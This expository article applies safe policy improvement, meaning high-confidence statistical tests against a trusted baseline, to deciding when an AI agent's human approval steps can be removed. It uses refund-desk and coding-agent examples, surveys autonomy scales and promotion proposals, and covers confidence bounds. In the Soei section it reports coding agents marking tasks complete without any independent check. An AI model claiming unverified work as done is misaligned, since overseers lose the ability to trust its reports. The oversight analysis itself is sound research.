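# Safe policy improvement as a rule for expanding an AI agent's autonomy

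## The rule and the argument for it

Safe policy improvement is a family of statistical methods for deciding when to replace a trusted way of acting with a new one. The methods come from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how machines can learn sequences of decisions from the rewards that follow them. Under all of these methods, the new way of acting takes over only when data show, at a confidence level fixed beforehand, that it performs at least as well as the old one. Thomas set out the idea in a doctoral dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015), and used a medical example to motivate it. Doctors have a treatment for a potentially fatal disease, and an analysis of past cases suggests a different one. Thomas would call the new treatment policy safe to deploy if and only if there is a high-confidence guarantee that it is at least as good as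 the current one.

A similar decision now comes up with AI agents, systems built on language models that carry out tasks by operating other software. A company will often start by having a person approve the agent's important actions, and hope to drop the approval later. Developers' published guidance is vague about when to do so. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends human oversight of high-risk actions, such as large refunds, "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows", but sets no threshold. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave, says the company aims "to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases", but gives no statistical test of trust. Safe policy improvement is one candidate for such a test.

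### The terms, at a refund desk

For example, an online shop might have an agent that handles refund requests. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order and drafts a decision, and a clerk approves each refund before the shop pays it. The shop would like to remove the clerk's approval step.

A policy is a rule for choosing an agent's action in each situation. Here the situation consists of the messages so far and the shop's records, and the actions include asking for a photograph, offering a replacement, paying and refusing. The rule can be random, so in the same situation the agent might ask for a photograph four times in five and pay at once one time in five. The baseline policy is the trusted one now in use, which at this shop means the agent and the clerk working together. The candidate policy, which might replace it, is the agent deciding alone.

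A trajectory records the situations, actions and rewards of one episode. At the refund desk, each request is one episode, from the first message to the closed file. Suppose auditors review each closed request and give a reward of 1 if the outcome was right and 0 if it was wrong, with no reward for the steps in between. The return is the total reward over the episode, so here it is also 1 or 0. Longer tasks can have rewards at many steps, and researchers often give later rewards less weight, but the return is still a single number per episode. A policy's performance is its expected return. For the refund desk, this is the share of requests that would have the right outcome over an unlimited number of requests of the same kind.

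The shop has a finite number of audited requests, so the agent's average score on them may exceed its true long-run average by luck. A lower confidence bound is a number computed from the data that exceeds the true value with probability at most δ, a small error probability that the user picks, commonly 0.05. In the simplest methods, the bound is the average minus a margin that shrinks as data accumulate. Suppose auditors score the agent's own uncorrected decisions on 400 requests and find 93% of them right. With δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula for scores between 0 and 1, gives a lower bound of about 87%. With 4,000 requests and the same 93%, the bound would be about 91%. If the agent and clerk together get 90% right, only the larger sample provides enough evidence to let the agent work alone.

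### The rule and its two errors

Write $\rho(\pi)$ for the performance of a policy $\pi$, $\pi_b$ for the baseline, $\pi_c$ for the candidate, and $L_\delta(\pi_c, D)$ for the lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance that the data $D$ yield at level $1-\delta$. The rule is:

$$\text{adopt } \pi_c \text{ if } L_\delta(\pi_c, D) \ge \rho(\pi_b); \text{ otherwise keep } \pi_b.$$

The rule works because a candidate that is worse than the baseline can pass only if its lower bound is above its true performance, and by definition that happens with probability at most δ.

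The formula treats the baseline's performance as known, which it seldom is. One can plug in an estimate, or one can bound the difference between the two policies directly, so that uncertainty about both enters the margin. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) takes the second course and adopts a new policy only if the lower bound on its improvement over the baseline is above zero. Many versions also permit a slack, written ζ. In *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) the requirement on the improved policy $\pi_I$ is

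$$\Pr\big(V^{\pi_I} \ge V^{\pi_B} - \zeta\big) > 1-\delta,$$

where $V$ is again performance and $\pi_B$ is the policy that produced the data. With ζ = 0.01 the refund agent could be right one percentage point less often than agent and clerk together and still count as safe.

The shop may promote an agent that is worse than the present arrangement, or hold back one that is better. The rule limits the probability of the first error to δ but doesn't limit the second. A shop that never promotes anything satisfies the rule, and Thomas points out that an algorithm which always answers "No Solution Found" is trivially safe. It therefore makes sense to report both a mistake rate (how often a method returns a policy worse than the baseline) and an improvement rate (how often it returns a strictly better one), as *Policy Learning with Abstention* does. Across more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic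 data, the paper's method kept the mistake rate at or below 0.05.

The guarantee applies to the whole procedure, which with probability at least 1 − δ either keeps the baseline or adopts an agent at least as good. It does not mean that an agent which has passed at δ = 0.05 is at least as good as the baseline with 95% confidence. Thomas shows this with an algorithm that ignores the data, returns nothing 95% of the time and otherwise returns some policy. The algorithm meets the definition of safety whatever the floor, but if the floor is higher than any policy can reach, every policy it returns is a bad one. The refund desk can face a milder form of this problem. Suppose the shop tests 100 candidates over the years, each on fresh data, and 90 of them are worse than the baseline. Up to 4.5 of those 90 will pass on average. If half of the 10 better ones also pass, nearly half of all promoted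 agents can be worse than what they replaced, even though the rule has worked as designed. How far to trust a particular promoted agent therefore also depends on how good the candidates were before testing.

### Near relations

The most common alternative, value maximization, is to pick the policy with the best average score. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) compares it with the safe rule using very simple policies. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers and a scoring model selects one, so each value of N is a policy and N = 1, the model's first answer, is the baseline. Value maximization picks the N with the highest estimated value. The safe rule picks a larger N only if the lower bound on its improvement is positive, and otherwise stays at 1. With limited data the safe rule may choose a smaller N, but as the sample grows it finds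 the best N among the candidates. The two rules can therefore choose differently when data are scarce, especially when there are many candidates, because the highest of many noisy averages is quite likely to be high by luck.

Unlike safe policy improvement, an absolute safety limit doesn't depend on how well the current policy performs. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) also starts from a safe policy, but works to a target risk level that the user sets. Suppose the shop will tolerate wrongful payouts on 1% of requests. If the agent and clerk together make them on 0.3% and the agent alone on 0.8%, the agent meets the limit but is clearly worse than the current arrangement. If the rates are 4% for the current arrangement and 3% for the agent alone, the agent is an improvement but exceeds the limit. Both tests can use much the same statistics, since a lower bound on performance can be compared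 with any floor, whether it comes from the current policy or from the user. A shop may well want to apply both.

Then there is the practice of keeping each new policy close to the old one. *Safe Policy Iteration* gives the reason for it: estimates made under one policy remain usable for another when both lead to similar situations, and similar policies do. *Deep SPI* (2025) restricts the ratio between the new and the old probabilities of each action, and proves for finite problems that a particular scheme of such updates improves the policy at every step. The theorem is about that scheme. It does not cover every policy in the neighbourhood, and a small step can perfectly well be a step down. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, give the arithmetic. Let the new policy make a share λ of the decisions and leave the rest to the old one. For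 small λ the change in performance is roughly

$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\gamma}\,A,$$

where γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on later rewards and $A$ is the average advantage of the new policy's choices over the old policy's, in the situations that the old policy reaches. If $A$ is negative, a small λ makes the loss small and leaves it a loss. An agent that copies the present refund desk in everything, except that it pays one fraudulent claim in a hundred that the clerk would have stopped, is very close to the baseline and worse than it.

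### Where the rule came from

The standard method at the time of Kakade and Langford's work was to estimate the value of each action and then switch, in every situation at once, to the actions that look best. If the estimates are off by as much as ε, the known guarantee allows performance to fall by up to 2γε/(1 − γ), which is 198 times the estimation error when the discount factor γ is 0.99. Kakade and Langford designed conservative policy iteration to fix this weakness. It proposes a new policy, estimates its average advantage over the old one from fresh runs, stops if the estimate is small, and otherwise mixes a little of the new policy into the old. With probability at least 1 − δ, every update improves performance and the process ends after a bounded number of updates. Performance here means an average over starting situations that the researcher chooses, which may differ from those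 the agent meets in use.

The 2002 method needed far too much data to be a practical safeguard. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) tested it on a four-by-four grid that a simulated agent had to cross, and found that it needed more trajectories than the paper's plots could show before it made a single change. The paper adds that the 2002 analysis was meant to explain how the method scales to larger problems, not to provide a practical guarantee. In the 2015 version, the user chooses a performance floor and a number δ. The algorithm searches for a promising candidate policy on one part of the data, tests it on the rest, and returns either that candidate or "No Solution Found". The probability that it returns a policy below the floor is at most δ. Setting the floor at the estimated performance of the policy already in use gives the rule stated above.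 Thomas and colleagues tried the algorithm on the grid, on a standard simulated driving problem and on advertising data from a Fortune 20 company.

Conservative policy iteration guarantees, with high probability, that a policy far enough from the best will improve. The 2015 algorithms give up this guarantee and may never change the policy at all. Thomas therefore renamed the method from "high confidence policy improvement", which wrongly implied that an improvement would come, to "safe policy improvement". Research on it continues, and *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, still poses the problem as improving on a given baseline with high probability.

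### From better policies to more autonomy

Several proposals from 2026 already tie an agent's authority to its record. In *The Digital Apprentice*, an agent moves up one skill at a time, from writing drafts that a person reviews to acting alone, and the promotion checks include the share of its outputs that people had to correct. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* stops requiring human approval for a class of actions after enough consecutive clean trials to bound the failure rate at a tolerance chosen for that class. This tolerance is an absolute limit in the sense above. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* likens the agent to a new employee whose responsibilities widen with sustained evidence of competence, but gives the agent no say in whether the evidence is sufficient.

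Safe policy improvement would add a comparison with how well the work goes now, under supervision. Letting an agent take more actions without prior approval changes how the work gets done, so it can count as a change of policy and fall under the rule. The argument needs six premises to reach the conclusion the rule's advocates would want, that expanding an agent's autonomy in this way will, with high probability, leave people no worse off than they are under the current supervision.

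1. The baseline is acceptable. The test compares the candidate with the baseline and with nothing else, so if the clerks at present turn away honest customers, an agent that turns away just as many will pass.

2. The reward scores what people care about. The bound concerns the return alone, and if the shop scored requests by customer ratings, an agent that paid every claim would look excellent while the shop lost money.

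3. The evidence comes from the conditions the promoted agent will meet. Past requests are a guide only to future requests that resemble them, and a clean record from a period when a clerk was rejecting the bad drafts may, as *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* warns, be evidence about the clerk.

4. The bound is valid. If the computed number lies above the true performance more often than δ allows, worse agents will pass more often than the shop agreed to accept.

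5. Enough data can be gathered to pass the test. Otherwise the clerk goes on approving every refund however good the agent has become, and the rule gives no way to expand autonomy at all.

6. The guarantee survives repetition. A single δ covers a single test, while an agent that moves from small refunds to large ones and then to closing accounts takes several, each with its own chance of error.

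## Levels of autonomy described as policies

When a company gives an AI agent more autonomy, it often leaves the model unchanged and shortens the list of actions that need a person's approval. The safety test compares two policies, so the company first has to identify the two it is choosing between.

### The approver as part of the baseline

In March 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, required the user to approve every file write and shell command by default (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). Because the user decides which of the model's proposed actions run, a session's log records the combined behaviour of the model and the user.

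Let $A$ be the autonomy level, the set of actions the agent may take without approval. In situation $s$ the model proposes action $a$ with probability $\mu(a\mid s)$, and the user approves a proposal outside $A$ with probability $h(s,a)$. After a rejection the user may type a different command or send the agent back with a correction. Write $\kappa(a\mid s)$ for the probability that this ends in action $a$. The policy at work is then

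$$\pi_A(a\mid s)=\mu(a\mid s)\,q_A(s,a)+r_A(s)\,\kappa(a\mid s),$$

where $q_A(s,a)$ equals 1 for actions in $A$ and $h(s,a)$ for all others, and $r_A(s)=\sum_a \mu(a\mid s)\,(1-q_A(s,a))$ is the probability of a rejection.

A promotion enlarges $A$. It leaves $\mu$ unchanged but sets $q_A$ to 1 for the newly permitted actions, which changes $\pi_A$ unless the user would have approved every such action anyway. Removing approval can therefore change the policy even when the model stays the same. A good record under supervision reflects the decisions of both the agent and its approver, so it doesn't automatically apply to the agent acting without approval.

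Rare rejections can still matter. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. If rejections fell independently at that rate, about 78% of sessions with 50 prompts would contain at least one. Real rejections probably cluster in certain sessions, which would lower the figure. The approval rate shows only how often the two policies differ. One rejection in a thousand commands may account for most of the difference in performance if the rejected command would have deleted a database. If a user approves everything without reading it, the promotion changes nothing.

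The candidate policy is seldom the agent acting alone. Users who stop approving each step can usually still interrupt. In Claude Code's auto mode, Claude makes the permission decisions itself while safeguards monitor actions before they run. This replaces one function $h$ with another, and the test should compare the whole new arrangement, including its safeguards, with the whole old one.

### What to fix before the test

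The company has to choose the baseline, the candidate, the episode, the reward and δ before looking at any results. Suppose it wants its coding agent to fix small bugs and merge the fixes into the product without approval.

An episode could start when someone assigns the bug and end 30 days after the merge. If it ended at the merge, the data would miss faults that surface later, which are much of what a reviewer is there to catch. The reward could be 1 if the fix works and nobody has to revert or repair it within the 30 days, and 0 otherwise. The company must also decide whether to subtract the reviewer's time from the reward. Suppose 96% of fixes are good with approval and 94% without. If the company subtracts three percentage points for reviewing, the baseline drops to 93% and the unsupervised agent can pass, although it ships more faulty fixes. Either choice may be reasonable, but the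 guarantee covers only the reward that the company chose.

With the episode and the reward held fixed, the company could still use any of three baselines:

| Baseline policy | Candidate policy | What differs between them | Source of baseline data | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A programmer fixes and merges the bug | The agent fixes and merges it without approval | Everything, from who reads the bug report to who merges | Past bugs that people fixed, which may have been harder or easier than the agent's | Moving this class of bugs from people to the agent |
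| The agent fixes it and a programmer approves each edit and the merge | The same agent fixes and merges it without approval | Only the approval step | Current supervised sessions | Dropping approval for this agent |
| The previous model, at its present autonomy level | The new model, at the same autonomy level | Only the model | Logs of the previous model | Replacing the model, with permissions unchanged |

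The right baseline for deciding whether to drop approval is the supervised agent. If a programmer alone gets 88% of fixes right, the agent alone 92%, and the agent with an approver 95%, then dropping approval lowers accuracy from 95% to 92%, even though the agent alone beats the programmer. Beating the previous model isn't sufficient evidence either. If both models worked under approval, the approver may have caught the new model's worst proposals, so the comparison doesn't directly measure how the new model would perform without approval. A company that upgrades the model and removes approval on the same day needs to compare the old model with approval against the new model without it.

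The statistics don't determine δ, so someone has to choose it. The people whom a mistaken promotion would harm have the best claim to do so, and they are often not the people who are tired of approving the agent's actions. It also makes sense to require a smaller δ where the newly permitted actions can do more damage. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, propose something similar for single actions rather than for promotion decisions. They define a delegation envelope, a set of actions that an institution authorizes in advance. An action falls inside the envelope if it is likely enough to suit the task, rest on admissible evidence, follow procedure and lie within the agent's authority. The required probability rises with the action's severity. In their example, a travel agent may rebook a domestic flight on its own if the cabin stays the same and the fare rises by no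 more than $200.

Armesto and Kolb also point out that steps permitted individually can be forbidden in combination. An institution may let a person draft a payment instruction or approve a payment, but not do both in the same workflow. An autonomy level written as a list of single actions can't express this rule. The return can account for it if the reward penalizes the forbidden combination, because the return covers the complete episode.

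### Levels named after the user's role

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea vehicles remotely. ARC adopts a newer scale made for AI agents, from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which names each of its five levels after the role left to the user.

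"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" illustrates the levels with a single request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and keeps the model, its tools and the computer the same at each level. At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans and directs the work while the agent suggests search queries or summarizes a document on demand. At level 2 the user is a collaborator. Both the user and the agent plan and carry out parts of the report, and the user can edit the agent's plan or take over its work at any time. At level 3 the agent leads and the user is a consultant, who gives feedback and preferences but may have no way to take control directly. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it needs a password, can't get past an obstacle or needs approval for a consequential action. At level 5 the user is an observer, with activity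 logs and an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability and from its agency, which depends on the tools it can use. An agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day without supervision has low agency and high autonomy. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that whether an action can be undone depends on the action, not on who approved it. So removing the approval requirement for editing a draft can be the same step on the autonomy scale as removing it for deleting a customer's records, and the difference in possible damage has to be included in the reward.

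The move from approver to observer fits the formula above quite well, because it mostly enlarges the set $A$. Levels lower on the scale also differ in who does the planning. A level 3 agent asks what kind of report the user would like, while a level 4 agent picks a format and asks only for confirmation. Moving between those levels changes both the agent's proposals and the user's responses, so both policies in the test must describe the user and the agent as a pair.

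Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" to measure how much help an agent needs. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate falls below a threshold $T$, evaluators repeat the tasks with a user who approves or rejects actions, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until the agent reaches $T$. This identifies the least user involvement the agent needs. The method would come close to the safety test if $T$ were set to the measured performance of the current arrangement and the lower confidence bound, rather than the observed success rate, had to reach it. An outside body could then certify the highest level of autonomy at which the agent may work, and renew the certificate whenever the agent or its environment changes.

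### What three proposals require for a promotion

The user-role levels include no rule for moving an agent from one level to the next. Three 2026 proposals add such a rule, but none makes promotion depend on a confidence bound, and only one, Soei, reports measured baselines.

*The Digital Apprentice* gives each skill its own tier. The agent begins by observing, then writes drafts in a sandbox where a person reviews all of them, then produces outputs that a person approves before they take effect, and finally acts alone under monitoring. The first step up needs only a person's authorization after an observation period. For the later ones, the system divides the agent's outputs on a skill into consecutive windows of $N$ and computes the correction rate $\rho(W_t)$, the share of outputs in window $t$ that a person had to correct. Promotion requires

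$$\rho(W_t)<\rho(W_{t-3}) \quad\text{and}\quad \rho(W_t)\le\tau_{\text{corr}},$$

where $\tau_{\text{corr}}$ is a fixed ceiling. If a validated quality scorer exists, a set share of the outputs must also clear a quality threshold. A person must then record an explicit authorization. Demotion needs no person: the system lowers the tier automatically when the correction rate passes a limit, or when the inputs look too unlike those the agent has seen.

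The rule compares an agent's correction rate with its rate three windows earlier, which doesn't show whether the work would go as well without the reviewer. The comparison is also noisy. If an agent's true correction rate stays at 5% and each window holds 100 outputs, the later window will still show a lower rate about 43% of the time by chance. An agent that needed no corrections in either window fails because its rate didn't fall. A low rate may also come from a reviewer who has stopped checking carefully, so the proposal recommends planting known errors to test for this. Its pilot tested the quality scoring but not the promotion rule. The pilot used a language model as judge on 40 to 60 prompts per condition and gave no confidence intervals.

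*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* focuses on whether old evidence still applies. The agent's owner declares a ceiling on its authority. Below that ceiling, a risk policy grants permissions based on claims about the agent, and evidence can support those claims only if it is valid and applies to present conditions. For example, a trading agent may have passed its evaluation under assumptions about market volatility. If a severe disruption breaks those assumptions, the evaluation is still an accurate record of what happened, but it no longer supports autonomous trading. The system may then cut the agent's position limits or require approval for each trade, even though the agent hasn't changed. New evidence can restore the agent's authority, up to the ceiling.

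This addresses the safety test's assumption that the evidence comes from the conditions the promoted agent will meet. But the proposal leaves the standard of evidence for a claim to a profile written for each domain. Its definition of authority requires neither a confidence bound nor a measured baseline, though a profile could require both, and a passed safety test could serve as one of the claims. The prototype ran in a single domain, trading through a simulated broker. Its tests checked, among other things, that authority shrank and recovered with the evidence, and that the gateway rejected orders authorized under permissions that had since changed.

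Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, start from records of actual work: 45 sessions in which one developer used a coding agent. They estimate that 23.4% of the episodes in which the agent edited code ended without any independent check after the last edit, with a 95% confidence interval from 17.1% to 35.7%. Of 322 to-do items that the agent marked complete after an edit, 42.2% had a check between the edit and the mark. From such measures they build a gate for each level:

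- To edit files under a person's approval, the agent needs accurate records of which edits took effect, and the person must see the rate of unchecked work at each hand-back.
- To edit and hand back work without approval at each step, it must have every claim of completion either verified or flagged, a rate of unchecked work at or below a target, and no leaked credentials.
- To run several sessions or sub-agents that build on one another, it needs a traceable record of every file that passes between them, and at least 95% of its completion claims verified on a set of reference tasks.
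- To merge and deploy unattended, it needs signed records of where each piece of code came from, completed tasks confirmed by a separate test of correctness, a log that auditors can replay, and automatic revocation if performance falls.

The gates compare observed values with fixed targets and don't test for improvement over the baseline. The target for verified claims is 95%, far above the supervised record of 42.2%, so an agent shown to reach 50% would beat the baseline and still miss the target. An agent that verifies 95 of 100 claims meets the target, although a one-sided 95% lower bound on its true rate is only about 90%. The prototype detects that a check ran but not whether it passed, so its baselines measure how well someone documented the work and are weak evidence of how often the code was right.

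*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* bounds the failure rate, which brings it closer to the statistical side of safe policy improvement. The full rule would need both such a bound and a measured baseline of outcomes under supervision.

### Sharing each decision

A promotion as described so far is all or nothing for each type of action. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, instead blends the AI's recommendation $u^{\text{AI}}$ with a recommendation $u^{\text{Ref}}$ from an independently validated process:

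$$u^{\text{Exec}}=\lambda\,u^{\text{AI}}+(1-\lambda)\,u^{\text{Ref}},\qquad 0\le\lambda\le 1.$$

At λ = 0 the organization follows the reference, and at λ = 1 it follows the AI. In conservative policy iteration, λ was the share of decisions that the new policy made, whereas here it is the AI's weight within each decision. This works for an investment portfolio, where one can hold an average of two allocations, but not for a choice between deleting a file and keeping it, which has no average.

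At each step, Dixon's method chooses the λ from a short list of values that maximizes expected long-run benefit minus penalties. The penalties are for operational risk, departing from the reference, intervening, and relying on the AI when beliefs about the market are uncertain, changing quickly or pointing to losses. The AI's stated confidence doesn't raise λ by itself, and λ did not change when the confidence figure changed but the evidence stayed the same.

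Dixon compared this method with five simpler strategies in simulated markets, using 100 runs for each level of AI quality. When the AI was persistently poor, Bayesian shrinkage scored best, at −0.0016 against −0.0022 for Dixon's method. Bayesian shrinkage is a simple rule that quickly pulls the decision back toward the reference. Dixon's method beat the runner-up when the AI was fragile (0.0482 against 0.0389), improving (0.0557 against 0.0077) or good (0.0472 against −0.0042). The score combined the AI's contribution with penalties for delegating under risk. This probably helped Dixon's method, which was built to maximize a similar objective. On risk-adjusted investment returns alone, it only tied for first place with a rule that follows the AI when its stated confidence is high.

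A separate set of 500 simulated runs per condition allows the comparison with the baseline that the safe rule requires. The table gives average annual growth.

| AI quality | Reference alone | AI alone | Blend | 95% interval for the blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% | 0.9% to 1.7% |
| Fragile | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% | 5.0% to 6.3% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 4.5% to 5.6% |
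| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% | 5.5% to 6.7% |

If we treat the reference's average as known, the blend passes with an improving or perfect AI. With a fragile AI, we can't show that it improves on the reference, and with a bad AI it is worse than the reference alone. Blending recovered most of what the bad AI would have lost, and the worst fall in value was slightly smaller than under the reference, but the safe rule would still have kept λ at zero.

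Dixon also replayed historical market data with stored AI outputs, some of them deliberately degraded. The method gave the AI an average weight of 0.17 when its outputs were unreliable and 0.54 when they were reliable. When the outputs were reliable, this caution reduced the risk-adjusted return from 1.56 for the AI alone to 0.39 for the blend. All of this evidence comes from simulation and replay, not from organizations using the method on live decisions.

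### How people extend autonomy in practice

Most users of coding agents extend autonomy without any formal test. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions had every action approved automatically in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. If so, they have replaced one supervised policy with another, and evaluating the agent without supervision would test a policy that these users don't run.

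The gradual increase in automatic approval fits a slow growth of trust, but the default settings required manual approval, and some users may simply have taken time to change them. The study also can't show that the extra autonomy was warranted, because people who reach 750 sessions may differ in skill and type of work from those who stop early. Inside the company, the success rate on users' hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is encouraging, but the tools and the users also changed over those months, so the figures don't isolate the effect of intervening less.

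Among requests made to Claude through Anthropic's API, 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex tasks. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. Claude made these classifications itself and could not see any review by customers elsewhere.

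Developers' safety frameworks have mostly used autonomy to decide when a model needs more safeguards, rather than when a particular agent should need fewer approvals. For example, Feng and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework treat a model's ability to complete certain tasks autonomously as a threshold for risk.

Anthropic came closer to the safe rule when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code for several of its subscription plans. It reported that auto mode "matched or outperformed manual review" on every measure it tested. Anthropic also says that, among team and enterprise adopters, auto mode users ship about 25% more code changes, though customers who chose the mode may already have differed from the rest. Manual review is the right baseline for a decision to drop approval, because it is the arrangement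 that auto mode replaces. But the comparison supports a decision about one product, and is not a standing policy that requires each further increase in autonomy to pass a test at a δ fixed in advance.

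## Confidence bounds and the safety test

Premise 4 is that the lower confidence bound is valid. A valid bound is fairly easy to compute when the candidate policy has already done the work and auditors have scored it, but harder when the only records come from the current policy. Thomas and colleagues designed High Confidence Policy Improvement for the harder case, and several later safety tests follow its approach.

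### Reweighting old records

The algorithm uses episodes that one policy produced to estimate how well another would do. It multiplies the return of each episode by an importance weight, which is the probability of the recorded actions under the candidate divided by their probability under the policy that produced them:

$$w(\tau)=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi_c(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

Suppose the refund desk's current policy asked a customer for a photograph and then paid. In that situation, it asks for a photograph 80% of the time, and after seeing such a photograph it pays 50% of the time. The candidate policy would ask 40% of the time and then pay 90% of the time. The weight is therefore (0.4/0.8) × (0.9/0.5) = 0.9. If auditors gave the request a return of 1, its importance-weighted return is 0.9.

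Episodes that are more likely under the candidate count for more, and the others count for less. On average this gives exactly the candidate's performance:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[w(\tau)R(\tau)]=\sum_\tau P_b(\tau)\,\frac{P_c(\tau)}{P_b(\tau)}\,R(\tau)=\rho(\pi_c).$$

The probability of an episode also depends on how customers respond. But customers respond to a given action in the same way under either policy, so the probabilities of their responses cancel and we don't need to model them.

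The method needs to know how likely the current policy was to choose each action it took. Software can log these probabilities, but a clerk who approves refunds can't. The shop would have to estimate the clerk's, and any errors would carry over into the bound. The current policy must also sometimes take the actions that the candidate prefers. If it never does, and returns can't be negative, the average comes out too low. The bound is still valid in that case, but a good candidate may fail the test.

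Weighted returns are also very uneven. In one of Thomas's experiments, with 500,000 episodes on a small grid, about 71% of the weighted returns fell into the lowest bar of the histogram, and the rest formed a long tail of rare high values. The unevenness gets worse as tasks get longer.

### One candidate, one test

A developer who tests several candidate policies on the same records and adopts one that passes can exceed the error rate the user accepted. Thomas and colleagues illustrate this with two policies. If both are worse than the floor, each has a probability of up to δ of passing by luck. The developer makes a mistake if either one passes, so the error rate can reach 2δ, or 10% where the user accepted 5%. A computer search may compare thousands of policies, which makes a lucky pass very likely.

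Their algorithm avoids this by using separate data for the search and the test:

1. It puts a fifth of the episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. It searches for one candidate using the training set alone. For each policy it considers, it predicts the lower bound that the policy would get from a test set of the actual size. Among policies that it expects to pass, it picks the one with the highest estimated performance. If it expects none to pass, it picks the one with the highest predicted bound.
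3. It computes that candidate's lower bound on the test set, once.
4. If the bound reaches the floor, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the baseline stays in use.

The test episodes aren't used to choose the candidate, and there is only one test, so the probability of adopting a bad candidate is at most δ regardless of the quality of the search. This holds even if a developer picks the candidate on a hunch. A poor search only makes the candidate less likely to pass.

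With few training episodes, the search tends to find a policy that looks excellent on those episodes but fails the test. To limit this, a second version of the algorithm searches only mixtures of the baseline with other policies. If the mixing weight λ is 0.5 and the baseline takes an action 40% of the time, the mixture must take it between 20% and 70% of the time. The algorithm chooses λ by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training set to check the search.

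The error limit applies to one run. If a developer runs the algorithm k times as data arrive, the limit rises to kδ. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the originally printed 2δ to kδ.

### Three lower bounds

The importance-weighted returns on the test set are $X_1,\dots,X_n$. Hoeffding's inequality, the simple formula used earlier for the refund desk, works badly here because its margin is proportional to the largest possible weighted return. If that maximum is 1,000, the margin is still about 12 after 10,000 episodes, even though performance lies between 0 and 1.

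The first of the three bounds is a concentration inequality that truncates the high values. It replaces each $X_i$ with $Y_i=\min\{X_i,c\}$ for some threshold $c$, and then computes

$$L_{\text{CI}}=\bar Y-\frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}-s_Y\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\bar Y$ is the average of the truncated values and $s_Y$ their standard deviation. Truncation can only lower the true average, so a valid lower bound on the truncated average is also valid for the original one. It also makes the middle term much smaller. With 10,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, that term is 0.86 if $c$ is 1,000 and 0.009 if $c$ is 10. Too low a threshold would discard too much of the average, so the algorithm uses a twentieth of the data to choose $c$ and computes the bound on the rest. An earlier method by Bottou and colleagues took its threshold from the same data that it used for the bound. As Thomas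 notes, this makes the method approximate, because the inequality requires a range fixed in advance.

Student's t-test gives the second bound:

$$L_{t}=\bar X-\frac{s_X}{\sqrt n}\,t_{1-\delta,\,n-1},$$

where $t_{1-\delta,n-1}$ is a number from a standard table, about 1.65 for δ = 0.05 and a large sample. This bound adds the assumption that the sample average follows a normal distribution. The central limit theorem makes that nearly true for large samples, but how large depends on the data.

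The third bound comes from the bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap. The computer draws 2,000 new samples of size $n$ from the data, with replacement, and sorts their averages. Without any correction, the bound for δ = 0.05 would be roughly the 100th lowest. The corrected method takes the average at rank $2001\,\Phi(z_L)$, where

$$z_L=z_0-\frac{z_{1-\delta}-z_0}{1+a\,(z_{1-\delta}-z_0)}.$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and $z_{1-\delta}$ is 1.645 for δ = 0.05. The number $z_0$ measures how far the share of resampled averages below the actual average is from one half, and $a$ measures how lopsided the data are. If both equal 0.05, the rank rises from about 100 to about 154, which raises the bound. The bootstrap assumes that the resampled averages vary as averages of fresh data would.

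Thomas and colleagues call their algorithm safe when it uses the concentration inequality and semi-safe when it uses either of the other two, because those rely on an assumption that is reasonable but strictly false. The extra assumption greatly reduces the amount of data needed. Suppose auditors find 93% of the refund agent's own decisions right and the floor is 90%. The agent would need about 200 audited requests to pass with the t-test, and about 1,000 with the truncated inequality and $c$ fixed at 1.

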